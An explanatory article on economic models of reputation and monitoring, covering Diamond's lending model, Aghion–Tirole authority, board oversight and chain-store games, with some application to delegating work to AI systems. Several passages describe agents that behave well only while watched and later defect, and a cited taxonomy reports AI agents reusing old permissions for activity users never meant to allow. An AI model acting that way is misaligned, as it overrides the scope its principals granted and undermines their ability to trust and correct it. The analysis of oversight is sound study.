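# Reputation models in economics and when it is rational to monitor a proven agent less

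## What monitoring, reputation and delegated authority mean in economics

In economics, a *principal* is someone who hands a task to another party, the *agent*, and cannot fully see how the agent carries it out. Shareholders are principals to their company's managers, and a car owner is principal to the mechanic. Problems arise because the two parties want somewhat different things and the agent knows more than the principal. The principal–agent problem became a standard topic in economics in the 1970s, and much of the literature on it concerns which bonus or contract would bring the agent's interests into line with the principal's. Economists who study checking ask more narrowly whether a principal should keep checking an agent who, unlike a new one, has already done the job well many times. The answer matters because each check takes time or money.

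Sometimes the principal cannot see what the agent does. A mechanic who bills for three hours, for example, may have worked only one. The temptation to act against the principal's interest when unobserved is called *moral hazard*. The principal may also not know what the agent is like, such as how able or honest he is. Economists call a lasting trait of this sort the agent's *type*. *Monitoring* means spending time, money or other resources to learn about the agent's actions or type, and a single act of monitoring is an inspection.

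### Reputation as a probability

In economics, an agent's *reputation* is the principal's current estimate, based on the agent's record, of the probability that the agent is of a good type or produces good work. The principal cannot observe the agent's type, but she can revise her estimate as results come in.

Suppose an agent is either careful and never fails, or careless and fails on 5% of tasks, and the principal initially thinks the two are equally likely. A careless agent completes n tasks without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the agent's reputation, meaning the principal's probability that the agent is careful, is 1/(1 + 0.95ⁿ) after n clean tasks. It rises from 50% to about 74% after 20 clean tasks and about 93% after 50.

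The agent may understand this and act on it. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort in each period, while a new customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. In a single encounter, low effort earns the firm more whatever the customer buys. The customer expects low effort and buys the standard product, so each side earns 1. With high effort and a customised product, the firm would have earned 2 and the customer 3. Now suppose customers think there is a small probability that the firm is a *commitment type*, which works hard in every period. With these payoffs, a customer buys the customised product once she thinks high effort is more likely than not. Each time an ordinary firm works hard when customers doubted it would, they substantially raise the probability they give to the commitment type.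 After enough of these increases, they buy the customised product. A sufficiently patient firm can therefore earn much more than 1 per period on average.

The ordinary firm in this model is a *strategic agent*, which means it behaves well only when the future value of being trusted, discounted to the present, exceeds the gain from misbehaving now. That discounted value is its *continuation value*. Mailath and Samuelson describe an incentive to "build, maintain, or milk" a reputation. A principal who has stopped monitoring should worry about milking, where the agent exploits its reputation for short-term gain.

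Economists have modelled reputation in other ways. Samuelson's lecture slides list several, including Bengt Holmström's work on *career concerns*, the incentive to work hard because present results affect what others will believe and pay later. The slides also cover a game in which rivals decide one after another whether to enter an incumbent's market. The rivals raise their probability that the incumbent is the tough commitment type when it fights an entrant, but their beliefs don't change when nobody enters. A period without a test therefore adds nothing to a reputation, which is easy to forget when counting years without an incident.

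### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on the next task, d the chance that monitoring prevents the failure, L the loss if it happens, and c the cost of monitoring. Without monitoring the principal expects to lose p × L. With monitoring she pays c and expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L. So monitoring pays when

p × d × L > c

or, put differently, while p is above c/(d × L). With c = $10, d = 0.9 and L = $1,000, the threshold is 10/900, or about 1.1%.

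She has to get p from the record. A principal with no idea of the agent's failure rate might begin by treating every rate q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. An agent with failure rate q produces n clean tasks in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Weighting each possible rate by that probability and averaging, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, gives the chance of failure on the next task:

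∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ dq ÷ ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 2)

The estimated chance of a problem on the next task is one half for a new agent. It falls to 1 in 10 after 8 clean tasks and to 1 in 90 after 88, the threshold below which monitoring is no longer worthwhile.

The number of clean tasks needed before a principal can reasonably stop checking depends heavily on the principal's initial belief about the agent. With the careful-or-careless agent above, the chance of failure on the next task is 5% times the chance that the agent is careless, and it drops below 1.1% after 25 clean tasks. Two principals with the same costs and the same record could reasonably stop checking at very different times if their initial beliefs differ.

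The example also assumes that tasks are independent, so 88 successes count as 88 separate pieces of evidence. It assumes a fixed failure rate, which rules out an agent who gets worse over time or behaves differently once the checking stops. The principal is assumed to notice every failure, including those that an inspection caught and corrected; if she counted those as successes, the agent would look more reliable than he is. She is also assumed to know that the loss is $1,000. A fixed, modest limit like this is called a *loss cap*, and a catastrophic loss would push the stopping point out in proportion. Finally, the rule covers only one period. It counts the loss that today's check prevents, but not what the principal learns from the check or how the agent acts because he expects one.

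Factory managers use a version of this rule when they buy parts. The consultant Michel Baudin (2017) describes the tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. It compares the cost of inspecting one item with the cost of letting a defect through, which is the threshold above with d equal to 1. In the practice Baudin describes, a plant accepts shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspects every unit from new or doubtful ones until the situation improves. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the conditions for this all-or-none rule, including that the plant tests the final product before it leaves and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. The plant therefore catches every defect before shipping and pays for a repair. A principal has no such final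 test if the agent's mistakes can reach the outside world unnoticed.

Tasks differ in the same respects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), on handing work to AI systems, sorts tasks by how hard it is to verify the result and whether anyone can undo the effects. Checking a mathematical proof takes little effort (low c, high d), while checking open-ended research takes a lot. Deleting a database can make L very large.

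### Checking less and handing over authority

People use "trust" to mean both no longer checking someone and giving them more power, but a principal can do either without the other. A manager can stop reading purchase orders but still sign every one. She can also let an employee buy without her signature and still audit every purchase at the end of the month.

The standard vocabulary comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, an agent investigates a set of projects and recommends one, while the principal also puts effort into learning about them. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she does best to approve whatever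 the agent proposes, since choosing blind could be worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If e is 0.9 and the principal cuts E from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent's share of decisions rises from 18% to 72%, while formal authority does not change.

So checking less hands over real authority. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a hypothetical extreme case in which an oversight committee formally commands an army of AI systems but approves whatever they propose, because every time it objected in the past, it ended up conceding that it was wrong.

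How much the principal checks depends in this model on the condition

(1 − α × e) × B = g′(E)

where B is her profit from the project she likes best, α is the fraction of B she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, and g′(E) is the marginal cost of her own investigation. She checks more when the stake B is larger, and less when the agent works harder or wants nearly what she wants. A good record would presumably work through α, though Aghion and Tirole take α as given and do not model how she comes to know it.

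They also distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring models. In an ordinary model, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes the agent behave better. In their model, the agent's job is to find good projects, and more checking makes him try less hard because the principal is more likely to overrule him. Monitoring less can then have some benefit even if the principal has learned nothing new about the agent.

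*Contingent delegation* lies between approving every decision and giving away the right to decide. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal reviews the work afterwards and can stop it at a cost. She stops it only when the loss from letting it continue would exceed that cost. Aghion and Tirole's examples are impeaching a president and taking over a company.

### The delegation ratchet

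A *delegation ratchet* is a pattern in which authority grows and monitoring falls after good performance, and neither reverses as readily after bad performance. The name resembles the older "ratchet principle", the habit among economic planners of using current performance to set future targets, which Weitzman (1980) analysed in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Under that principle, an enterprise that does well this year faces a harder target next year, whereas a delegation ratchet gives a successful agent more freedom.

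A principal who follows the one-period rule, and whose costs don't change, can start monitoring again after she has stopped. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of failure after f failures in n tasks is (f + 1)/(n + 2). If she stops monitoring after 88 clean tasks and the agent fails on the next one, her estimate rises from 1/90, or about 1.1%, to 2/91, or about 2.2%. She then monitors again until another 89 clean tasks bring the estimate back to 1/90.

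The principal may not return to monitoring because she has lost the skill to do it well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and becomes worse at noticing what a contract has left out. In the rule, this loss of skill lowers d. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the threshold doubles to 2.22%, and the 2.20% that follows the failure on task 89 no longer justifies a check. The principal then does not resume monitoring, even though she follows the rule exactly.

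Another possible explanation is a promise. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models a principal who relies on a better-informed agent with interests of his own. As Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) explains, the manager cannot pay bonuses, so she rewards the employee with future autonomy. Recommendations that serve the firm earn him more say later, and selfish ones reduce it. To maintain the incentive, she has to keep promising more, until the employee permanently has either full discretion or none. She could break her word, but then he would have no reason to consider the firm's welfare. Kellogg Insight's example is the Sears mail-order catalogue division, which had earned so much power in its good years that executives could not overrule it once it was losing money. One company's story does not test the model,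 and the result depends on the lack of cash rewards, but the model shows that a ratchet can arise without anyone making a mistake.

Authority can also persist because nobody withdraws it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, attributes 44 of its 695 cases to permissions that outlived their purpose. In 28 of them, agents used earlier access or authority for later activities that the user had not meant it to cover. The taxonomy does not link these cases to earlier good performance, so they are evidence only that authority was not withdrawn.

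### Where the positions part

Some economists regard the decline in monitoring as correct updating, because each clean task lowers p and a principal who pays $10 to prevent an expected loss of $5 is wasting money. In Douglas Diamond's well-known model of lending, for example, borrowers with good records move from monitored bank loans to unmonitored debt.

Others object that trusting an agent changes how he behaves, so he must still be inspected even when his record is spotless. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that if others see an agent's behavior only through noisy signals, he cannot permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium without that reputation.

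A different complaint, common in research on automation, is that monitors relax more than the evidence warrants. *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?*, a summary of that research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes operators who assume a system is working under routine conditions and may overlook signs that it is not.

Much of this disagreement is about whether an agent's failure rate is a fixed trait or depends on being observed. If it is fixed, the 88 clean tasks are good evidence about the 89th, but if the agent was behaving because someone was checking, they are evidence only of how it behaves when checked. The positions also differ on whether a clean record gives the principal useful evidence about *tail risk*, the risk of a very rare loss far larger than any in the record, and whether good conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes. The remaining disputes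 are about the monitor, and only observation can settle them. One is whether she resumes checking after a failure, as the arithmetic requires. The other is whether people who supervise AI agents reduce their checks at close to the pace the evidence supports.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that principal-agent theory developed around utility-maximising agents in contractual relationships and applies only imperfectly to AI. A principal can estimate an AI agent's failure rate from its record, as she would a supplier's. It is much less clear whether the agent has a continuation value to protect, and so any reason to care about its reputation.

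## The case that a good record justifies less monitoring

Under the one-period rule, each clean task lowers the estimated chance of failure until a check costs more than it saves. Diamond (1991), in *Monitoring and Reputation*, gave a stronger reason to check a proven agent less. In his model, a good record also gives the agent a reputation to lose. Once that reputation is valuable enough, he behaves well without monitoring, and the principal gains nothing by paying for more inspections.

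The principals in this model are lenders, and the agents are companies that need to borrow. A company can take a loan from a bank, which monitors how the company uses the money and charges for the monitoring. It can also sell bonds directly to investors, who don't monitor it and rely on its public record of repayment. Diamond worked out which companies would choose each option and when a company would switch.

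### Three types of borrower

In each period, a borrower with no money of his own needs one unit to invest in a project. A safe project returns G for certain. A risky project returns a larger amount, B, with probability π and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders can always earn R elsewhere. The safe project is worth funding because G is larger than R, but the risky one is not, because its average return, πB, is smaller than R.

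Good borrowers have only the safe project, and bad borrowers have only the risky one. A third type, the strategic agent, chooses between the two projects each period. The risky project tempts him because he keeps the extra gain if it succeeds, while the lender takes the loss if it fails.

Lenders know how common each type of borrower is, but they see only whether a borrower repaid, not his type, his choice of project or his earnings. If he doesn't repay, the lender can have the project liquidated, which destroys whatever it earned, so every borrower repays if he can.

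A lender can also pay C to monitor. If a strategic borrower chooses the risky project, monitoring detects this with probability P. It never raises a false alarm. It also never catches bad borrowers, who have no choice of project, so they drop out only when their projects fail. A lender who catches a strategic borrower refuses the loan, and in the main version of the model nobody lends to that borrower again. Nobody lends again to a borrower who has defaulted.

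### Good conduct with and without a monitor

Suppose a strategic borrower owes r at the end of the period. Let V be his continuation value, which here means the value of being able to go on borrowing with a clean record. The safe project gives him G − r + V. The risky one gives him π(B − r + V), because if it fails he gets nothing now and no loans later. He chooses the safe project if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

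r ≤ (G − πB)/(1 − π) + V

Under monitoring, the risky project pays off only if he escapes detection and the project then succeeds. The probability of both is π(1 − P), and putting that in place of π gives

r ≤ (G − π(1 − P)B)/(1 − π(1 − P)) + V

The amount a borrower owes depends on his reputation, because lenders who can't tell the types apart charge everyone for the defaults of the bad borrowers. If a share b of the borrowers with his record are bad and repay with probability π, and the rest choose safe projects, the chance of repayment is 1 − (1 − π)b. To earn R on average, a lender must charge r = R/(1 − (1 − π)b). If she also monitors, at cost C, she must charge (R + C)/(1 − (1 − π)b).

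Take R = 1, G = 1.3, B = 2.2, π = 0.45, P = 0.5 and C = 0.05. The fraction is 0.56 in the first condition and 1.04 in the second. A borrower in his last period has V = 0, and he gambles either way because he owes more than these amounts, at least 1 without monitoring and at least 1.05 with it. These values fit Diamond's main case, which assumes that neither a good credit rating nor a monitor alone is enough to keep a strategic borrower honest in his last period.

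Suppose that 30% of the borrowers with a given record are bad. An unmonitored borrower owes 1.20 and behaves only if V is at least 0.63. A monitored borrower owes more, 1.26, but behaves if V is at least 0.22. Monitoring therefore costs 0.05 per loan and reduces the continuation value needed for good conduct by about two thirds. If only 5% are bad, an unmonitored borrower owes 1.03 and behaves if V is at least 0.46.

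A borrower whose V is 0.5 therefore needs a monitor when lenders think he has a 30% chance of being bad, but not when they think the chance is 5%. He faces the same temptations in both cases, but his better reputation in the second lets him borrow more cheaply, so he has more to gain from the safe project.

### From bank loans to bonds

V rises as a borrower's record grows, because a borrower who expects to pay less in future has more to lose. Working out the whole path takes a few more assumptions. Suppose 55% of new borrowers are good, 30% are bad and 15% are strategic, the horizon is very long, and a unit received next period is worth 0.64 today. (That is heavy discounting for one year, but reasonable for a loan that runs for several.) Each round of repayment then removes 55% of the remaining bad borrowers from the group with clean records.

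| Loan | Share of bad borrowers | V the borrower has | V needed without monitoring | V needed with monitoring | Where he borrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.22 | Bank |
| Second | 16% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.11 | Bank |
| Third | 8% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.06 | Bonds |
| Fourth | 4% | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.03 | Bonds |

In what Diamond calls a life cycle, a borrower starts at a bank that monitors him, repays twice, and then sells bonds for as long as his record stays clean. The bond buyers have good reason not to monitor him. They still face a default about 4% of the time on the third loan, but all of those defaults come from bad borrowers, whom a monitor could not have detected anyway. Monitoring would add 0.05 to the cost of the loan without changing anyone's behaviour.

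Lenders stop monitoring a borrower with a clean record because they have worked out that gambling no longer pays him. His record makes them surer that he is not a bad borrower, but he could still be a strategic one, who would gamble if it paid. A strategic borrower who behaves under monitoring never loses his clean record, so his type becomes more common among the survivors as the bad ones default, rising from 15% of the group at the first loan to about 20% at the third.

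An impatient borrower never reaches that stage. If he values a unit next period at less than about 0.59 today, V stays too small even with a perfect reputation, and he needs a monitor for as long as he borrows. This follows from a general condition in Diamond's paper, so a long clean record justifies less monitoring only for agents who care enough about the future.

Diamond had studied the same borrowers without any monitor two years earlier, in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989). In that model, if enough borrowers are bad, reputation doesn't improve a new borrower's conduct at first, because he owes so much that his future isn't worth protecting. If no borrowers are bad, his interest rate never changes, and reputation either works from the first loan or doesn't work at all. *Diamond (1989)* (2016), a reader's summary of the paper, describes one possible path for a strategic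 borrower. He gambles at the start, survives by luck, and then behaves well for a long stretch to protect his now valuable record. That clean record is useful because it separates him from the bad borrowers, though it may partly reflect luck.

Diamond predicts the life cycle but doesn't test it. He suggests comparing bank loans with commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell directly to investors, but warns that American rules capping interest on bank deposits distorted lending until 1986. Some historical evidence supports the prediction. Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own paper money, and anyone holding a note was in effect lending to the bank that issued it. According to *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, the notes of new banks traded at an extra discount, which gave holders a reason to monitor those banks by returning the notes and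 demanding payment. As holders learned that a new bank could pay, the discount shrank. Here too, a record earned under monitoring led to easier terms, although the banks were a different kind of borrower from those in the model.

### Borrowers at the bottom

Monitoring does not always fall as reputation rises, because borrowers with the worst ratings may also go unmonitored. They have very little to lose, so they aren't much afraid of being caught.

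Suppose the new borrower in the example has a V of only 0.1, well under the 0.22 he would need, so he gambles even with a monitor. The monitor can then only screen borrowers, catching half of the strategic ones and refusing them loans. At a repayment of 1.26, monitoring that changes a strategic borrower's behaviour raises the lender's expected return by about 0.10 per loan, averaged over all borrowers. Monitoring that only screens raises it by about 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 it costs.

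In this example nobody lends, because unmonitored lenders would have to ask for 1.33 to break even and screening lenders for 1.36, while a good borrower's project returns only 1.3. If monitoring were free, screening lenders could ask for 1.29 and the loans would go ahead. The outcome also depends on the other numbers. For example, if strategic borrowers are rare, low-rated borrowers may sell bonds without a monitor, since there is little misconduct to prevent. Only the borrowers in the middle, whose reputation is too weak to discipline them but strong enough to make them fear exposure, are reliably worth monitoring. So a lack of supervision doesn't show that an agent is trusted.

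Very good monitoring can also weaken itself. With P at 0.9 and C at 0.02, monitoring keeps a strategic borrower honest even if he has no future to protect. But lenders will then lend to a borrower they know to be strategic, as long as they monitor him every time. Getting caught therefore no longer ends his borrowing, and borrowing under permanent monitoring is worth about 0.50 to him with the same discounting as before. When 30% of borrowers are bad, he now needs a V of at least 0.43 to behave, up from zero. Diamond concludes that the promise of cheap monitoring later can remove the fear of getting caught that makes monitoring work today.

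### When lenders go back to monitoring good borrowers

A borrower's record can stay perfect while his reasons for behaving well weaken. If R rises permanently from 1 to 1.1, even a borrower whom lenders are certain is not bad earns 0.2 instead of 0.3 on each safe project, and his V falls from 0.53 to 0.36. He now needs a V of 0.54 to behave without a monitor, so he would gamble. Under a monitor he needs only 0.11 and has 0.27, so he goes back to the bank.

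Diamond obtains the same result when future profits fall across the whole economy. Higher-rated companies turn to banks in such periods, while some lower-rated ones lose their loans because monitoring no longer changes what they do. Banks end up with safer customers on average, partly because the best companies have come to them, though to an outsider it may look as if nervous bankers have decided to lend only to the best companies. The interest rate on the average bank loan rises by less than market rates do, because the average customer is less likely to default.

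A principal outside banking can't decide how much to monitor from a past record alone. She also needs to know whether the relationship is still worth as much to the agent as it was when he earned the record. The effect of interest rates is less certain. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, adds financial frictions to the 1989 model and finds that reputation can stop restraining risk-taking when interest rates decline over time and borrowers become able to promise more of their returns to lenders.

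### Updating and bargaining on company boards

In Diamond's model, the lender monitors to prevent misconduct. A board of directors often monitors a chief executive instead to find out whether he is any good. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, modelled this purpose separately, and his result comes close to a pure case of belief-updating.

Neither the board nor the executive knows his ability. The board's estimate has an average μ and a precision τ, which is higher the more the board already knows. By spending effort, the board can raise the probability p that it receives a signal y of his ability, with precision s. Its new estimate is then

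(τμ + sy)/(τ + s)

The expected ability of a replacement is set at 0, so the board dismisses the executive if its new estimate of his ability is below 0. The signal has value only if it might lead to a dismissal, because otherwise the board would keep him without it. The board raises p until the value of the signal, multiplied by δ, which measures the board's diligence or independence, equals the marginal cost of monitoring.

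If τ and s are both 1 and μ is 0.5, the signal has a 24% chance of leading to a dismissal and is worth 0.10. If a good performance raises μ to 1, the chance drops to 8% and the value to 0.025. Better knowledge lowers the value even more. If μ stays at 0.5 but τ rises from 1 to 4, the signal is worth only 0.001. If δ is 1 and monitoring costs p²/2, the board chooses p equal to the signal's value, so it monitors with probability 10%, 2.5% and 0.1% in the three cases. Hermalin proves that, in general, monitoring falls as either the estimate or its precision rises. A board should therefore monitor an executive hired from outside more closely than an equally promising insider, because it knows less about the outsider.

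Hermalin also derives a drawback. Other things being equal, an executive whom the board rates highly works less hard. The board is less likely to monitor him and less likely to dismiss him over what it finds, so he gains less by trying to impress it.

A successful executive may also want less monitoring and be able to get it. In Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the executive and the existing directors negotiate, openly or not, over who will fill vacancies on the board. The board first revises its estimate of the executive's ability based on the company's performance. It can then dismiss him, or keep him and bargain over his salary and the make-up of the board. Afterwards the board decides whether to spend resources on another signal about him, and a less independent board is less likely to do so. An executive who has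 performed unusually well is hard to replace, which gives him bargaining power. Because he values his job for more than the salary, he uses some of that power to get a less independent board.

Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explain why directors give up independence more readily than money. The board starts at its preferred level of independence, so a small move away from it causes very little loss, whereas a pay rise costs its full amount. Suppose the board's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred independence, which is 0.8. Moving to 0.7 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a raise of 0.1 adds 0.1. The board therefore gives the executive more of what he wants through weaker oversight. Several studies of company data fit this account, although one of them finds no sign that boards become less independent as an executive's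 tenure lengthens.

Updating and bargaining look alike from outside, because in both cases good performance raises the board's estimate of the executive's ability and lighter monitoring follows. A board that is only updating cuts monitoring because the signal is now worth less to it. A board that is also bargaining cuts monitoring further as a concession to keep the executive, and so monitors less than it would choose to if he had no say.

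The difference matters most if his performance then gets worse. In Hermalin's equation, bargaining lowers δ. Suppose the board's estimate of an executive rises from 0.5 to 1 and then falls back to 0.5, with its precision unchanged. A board that only updates its beliefs cuts monitoring from 10% to 2.5% and then restores it to 10%. A board that has also let δ fall from 1 to 0.5 raises monitoring only to 5%. Bargaining can therefore produce a delegation ratchet even if the directors never misjudge him.

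Adams and colleagues still caution against treating a weak board as a mistake. Companies choose their boards in response to the problems they face, so a weak board may be a poor arrangement but still the best one available. Losing an outstanding executive could hurt shareholders more than the monitoring would help them. That defence depends on directors bargaining in the shareholders' interests, but in the model directors also want to avoid the effort of monitoring.

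### How close control discourages initiative

In the cases so far, reducing monitoring was at best harmless, because the monitor was no longer useful or the resources were better used elsewhere. In Aghion and Tirole's model, less monitoring can help, because close checking discourages the agent from looking for good projects.

The agent's effort e satisfies (1 − E) × b = k′(e), where E is the principal's chance of success, b is what the agent gains if his project goes ahead, and k′(e) is his marginal cost of effort. As E rises, the left side shrinks, so the agent puts in less effort.

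Suppose b is 1 and his effort costs e²/2, so that e = 1 − E. The principal earns 1 from her favourite project and on average 0.6 from his, and her investigation costs 0.75E². If she decides how much to investigate while taking his effort as fixed, she chooses E = 0.44, he chooses e = 0.56, and her expected profit is 0.48. If she could commit to E = 0.2, he would raise his effort to 0.8 and her profit would be 0.55. She gains only because he works harder, since the same cut would have lowered her profit to 0.44 if his effort had stayed at 0.56.

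A manager's promise to monitor a subordinate less is hard to keep, because once he has done his work, she would like to investigate more than she said she would. If she has too many subordinates, she can't, so overload can help her keep the promise better than good intentions would. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, along with urgent decisions, lenient rules and reputation.

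Suppose a good record raises her estimate of the average value of his proposals from 0.6 to 0.8. If his effort stayed the same, she would cut her investigation from 0.44 to 0.37. But he works harder as she investigates less, which makes investigation less necessary, so she cuts it further, to 0.29. More than half of the total fall comes from this feedback.

Strong control can also discourage an agent who has to invest in the job before he knows how the principal will treat him. Adams and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of a model by Almazan and Suarez. An executive can make an effort that improves the company's prospects. Later, an opportunity may come up that would suit a different executive equally well. A strong board can then threaten to replace him and take back the benefit he expected from the job. He would gain nothing extra from the effort, so he doesn't make it.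 A weak board can replace him only if he failed to make the effort, which gives him a reason to make it, so the company may do better with one.

These arguments apply poorly to embezzlement or reckless gambling, which monitoring tends to deter. A principal who worries about both misconduct and lost initiative needs to know which one a given inspection affects.

### What the argument assumes

Diamond's case for unmonitored lending depends on two conditions that may not hold for an ordinary principal. A lender in the model can lose no more than the one unit he lends. The loan also stays the same size as the borrower's reputation improves, so the borrower's temptation to misbehave doesn't grow. The first condition fails for a principal who faces tail risk, and the second fails for one who gives a proven agent larger jobs.

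The model assumes that every lender sees every default, so one failure can end a borrower's credit everywhere, and this threat keeps him honest. If later lenders miss half of all defaults, a borrower who gambles and fails loses on average only half of V, the value of his future credit. V must then be twice as large to keep him from gambling. In the case with 5% bad borrowers, the V needed without a monitor rises from 0.46 to 0.93. A principal who keeps an agent's failures private weakens the threat in the same way.

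Lenders must also be able to predict unmonitored conduct from a record earned under monitoring. In Diamond's model they can, because they know what the strategic borrower stands to gain and lose, and can calculate when he will behave without monitoring. If they get that wrong, they cannot tell from the record. For example, a borrower whose V is 0.4 when lenders believe it is about 0.5 will behave on both bank loans, because under monitoring he needs a V of only 0.22 for the first and 0.11 for the second. His first bond is unmonitored and requires 0.48, so he gambles. Until then, his record is identical to that of a borrower who goes on behaving.

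The horizon has to be long because in the final period V is zero and, with the numbers used here, a strategic borrower gambles whether or not anyone is monitoring him. Diamond deals with this by letting the number of periods grow without limit, so the end is always far off. Misconduct near the end of a relationship can occur in the model, but Diamond sets it aside as a separate problem.

A borrower's type never changes either. In reality, a company that acquires new managers keeps its old record but may change its habits. Lenders start out knowing how common each type is and revise their beliefs correctly after every repayment, as do the directors in Hermalin's model. *Biased Monitors* (Hermalin, 2017) relaxes this assumption by considering boards that commit the base-rate fallacy, giving too little weight to what they knew before the latest evidence. Hermalin finds that this bias can harm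 a company but can sometimes help it.

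## Why a secure reputation can weaken the agent's reason to behave

In Diamond's lending model, a borrower behaves better as his record grows, because he has more to lose. Other economists have built models in which the opposite happens, for two main reasons. An agent near the end of a relationship has little reason to protect the trust he has earned, because he has little time left to use it. And once principals feel sure what an agent is like, one more bad result barely changes their opinion of him, so it does him little harm.

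### The chain store and its last few rivals

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied what happens as a relationship approaches its end, using a game devised by Reinhard Selten. In the game, a chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one after another. If a rival stays out, it earns 0 and the store earns an amount a greater than 1. If the rival enters and the store gives in, the rival earns b, a number between 0 and 1, and the store earns 0. If the store fights, for example with a price war, the rival earns b − 1 and the store earns −1, so both lose money. Each rival knows what happened to the earlier ones.

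A store that faces a single rival gives in, since 0 is better than −1, so the rival enters. Selten pointed out that the same happens in a series of any fixed length. The store gives in to the last rival because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-last rival therefore can't deter the last, so the store gives in there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This became known as the chain-store paradox, because most people would expect a store facing many rivals to fight a few early ones.

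Kreps and Wilson's one change is that rivals think there is a small probability, p, that the store is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than give in even if it had only one rival. This probability is the store's reputation. An ordinary store can now gain by fighting, because rivals may think it is tough.

A rival that expects a fight with probability f earns b − f on average, so it enters only if f is at most b. Because a tough store always fights, Bayes' rule implies that a fight raises the store's reputation from p to p/f, which is at least p/b. If b is 0.5, every fight that a rival was willing to risk at least doubles the store's reputation. Reputation can't rise above 100%, so only a limited number of rivals will risk a fight.

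Kreps and Wilson turn this into a rule. When n rivals are left, counting the one about to decide, that rival stays out if the store's reputation p is greater than bⁿ and enters if p is less than bⁿ. With b = 0.5, the last rival stays out only if the store's reputation is above 50%. The threshold is 25% with two rivals left, 12.5% with three and just under 0.1% with ten, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough keeps a rival out while ten or more remain. Apart from some borderline cases, the rule describes the only equilibrium in which a fight never makes rivals think the store is less likely to be tough.

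Suppose p is 10% and the store faces 20 rivals. The first 17 stay out, because 10% is above the threshold for each of them. With three left, the threshold rises to 12.5% and the next rival enters. A tough store fights, and an ordinary one now fights with probability one third, so the rival expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. If the store gives in, everyone knows it is ordinary and both remaining rivals enter. If it fights, its reputation rises to 25%, and the second-last rival is indifferent between entering and staying out.

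The store's record contains no sign of the change. Its reputation is 10% at the start and still 10% after 17 quiet rounds, because no rival has tested it. If an early rival had entered by mistake, the store's reputation would still have been 10%, because an ordinary store would have fought for certain, as a tough one would. Good conduct is no evidence of an agent's type when every type has reason to behave well. Rivals stay out early on because the store has so much future business to protect, and this deterrent disappears as the rounds run out.

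The store must also care about the future. If it values a unit next period at less than 1/(a + 1) of a unit today, which is one third when a is 2, it gives in to the first rival that enters. The result is the same whether the store faces 20 different rivals or the same one 20 times, so it also applies to a principal who deals with one agent for a known period.

### Lending in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this kind of equilibrium with a game closer to ordinary delegation. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and if the lender does, the borrower either repays or defaults. Every lender knows what happened on the earlier loans.

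Schmidt (1994) reanalysed the data in a doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, and gives the payoffs for one version in francs, which the players later exchanged for dollars. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted and earned 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 if he got no loan. In this version the experimenters gave 33% of borrowers different payoffs, which made them prefer to repay. The lenders knew the percentage but not which borrowers these were.

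A lender breaks even if the chance of repayment is 11/14, or about 79%. This number corresponds to b in the chain-store game, so a lender with n loans left should lend if the borrower's reputation for honesty is above (11/14)ⁿ. Assuming exactly one third of borrowers are honest, an ordinary borrower's equilibrium strategy is as follows.

| Loan | Reputation if he has repaid every loan so far | Chance that an ordinary borrower defaults |
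|---|---|---|
| First to third | 33% | 0% |
| Fourth | 33% | 19% |
| Fifth | 38% | 35% |
| Sixth | 49% | 42% |
| Seventh | 62% | 56% |
| Eighth | 79% | 100% |

From the fourth loan on, an ordinary borrower becomes more likely to default as his reputation improves. Lenders know this, but they also know that each repayment makes it less likely that the borrower is ordinary. The two effects cancel out, so from the fifth loan the overall chance of default stays at 21%, the most a lender will accept. In this equilibrium, lenders always make the first four loans, but from the fifth they lend only about 64% of the time.

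The players behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Schmidt reports that defaults became more common in almost every successive period, although borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Lending often matched the prediction too, but lenders sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which the theory rules out.

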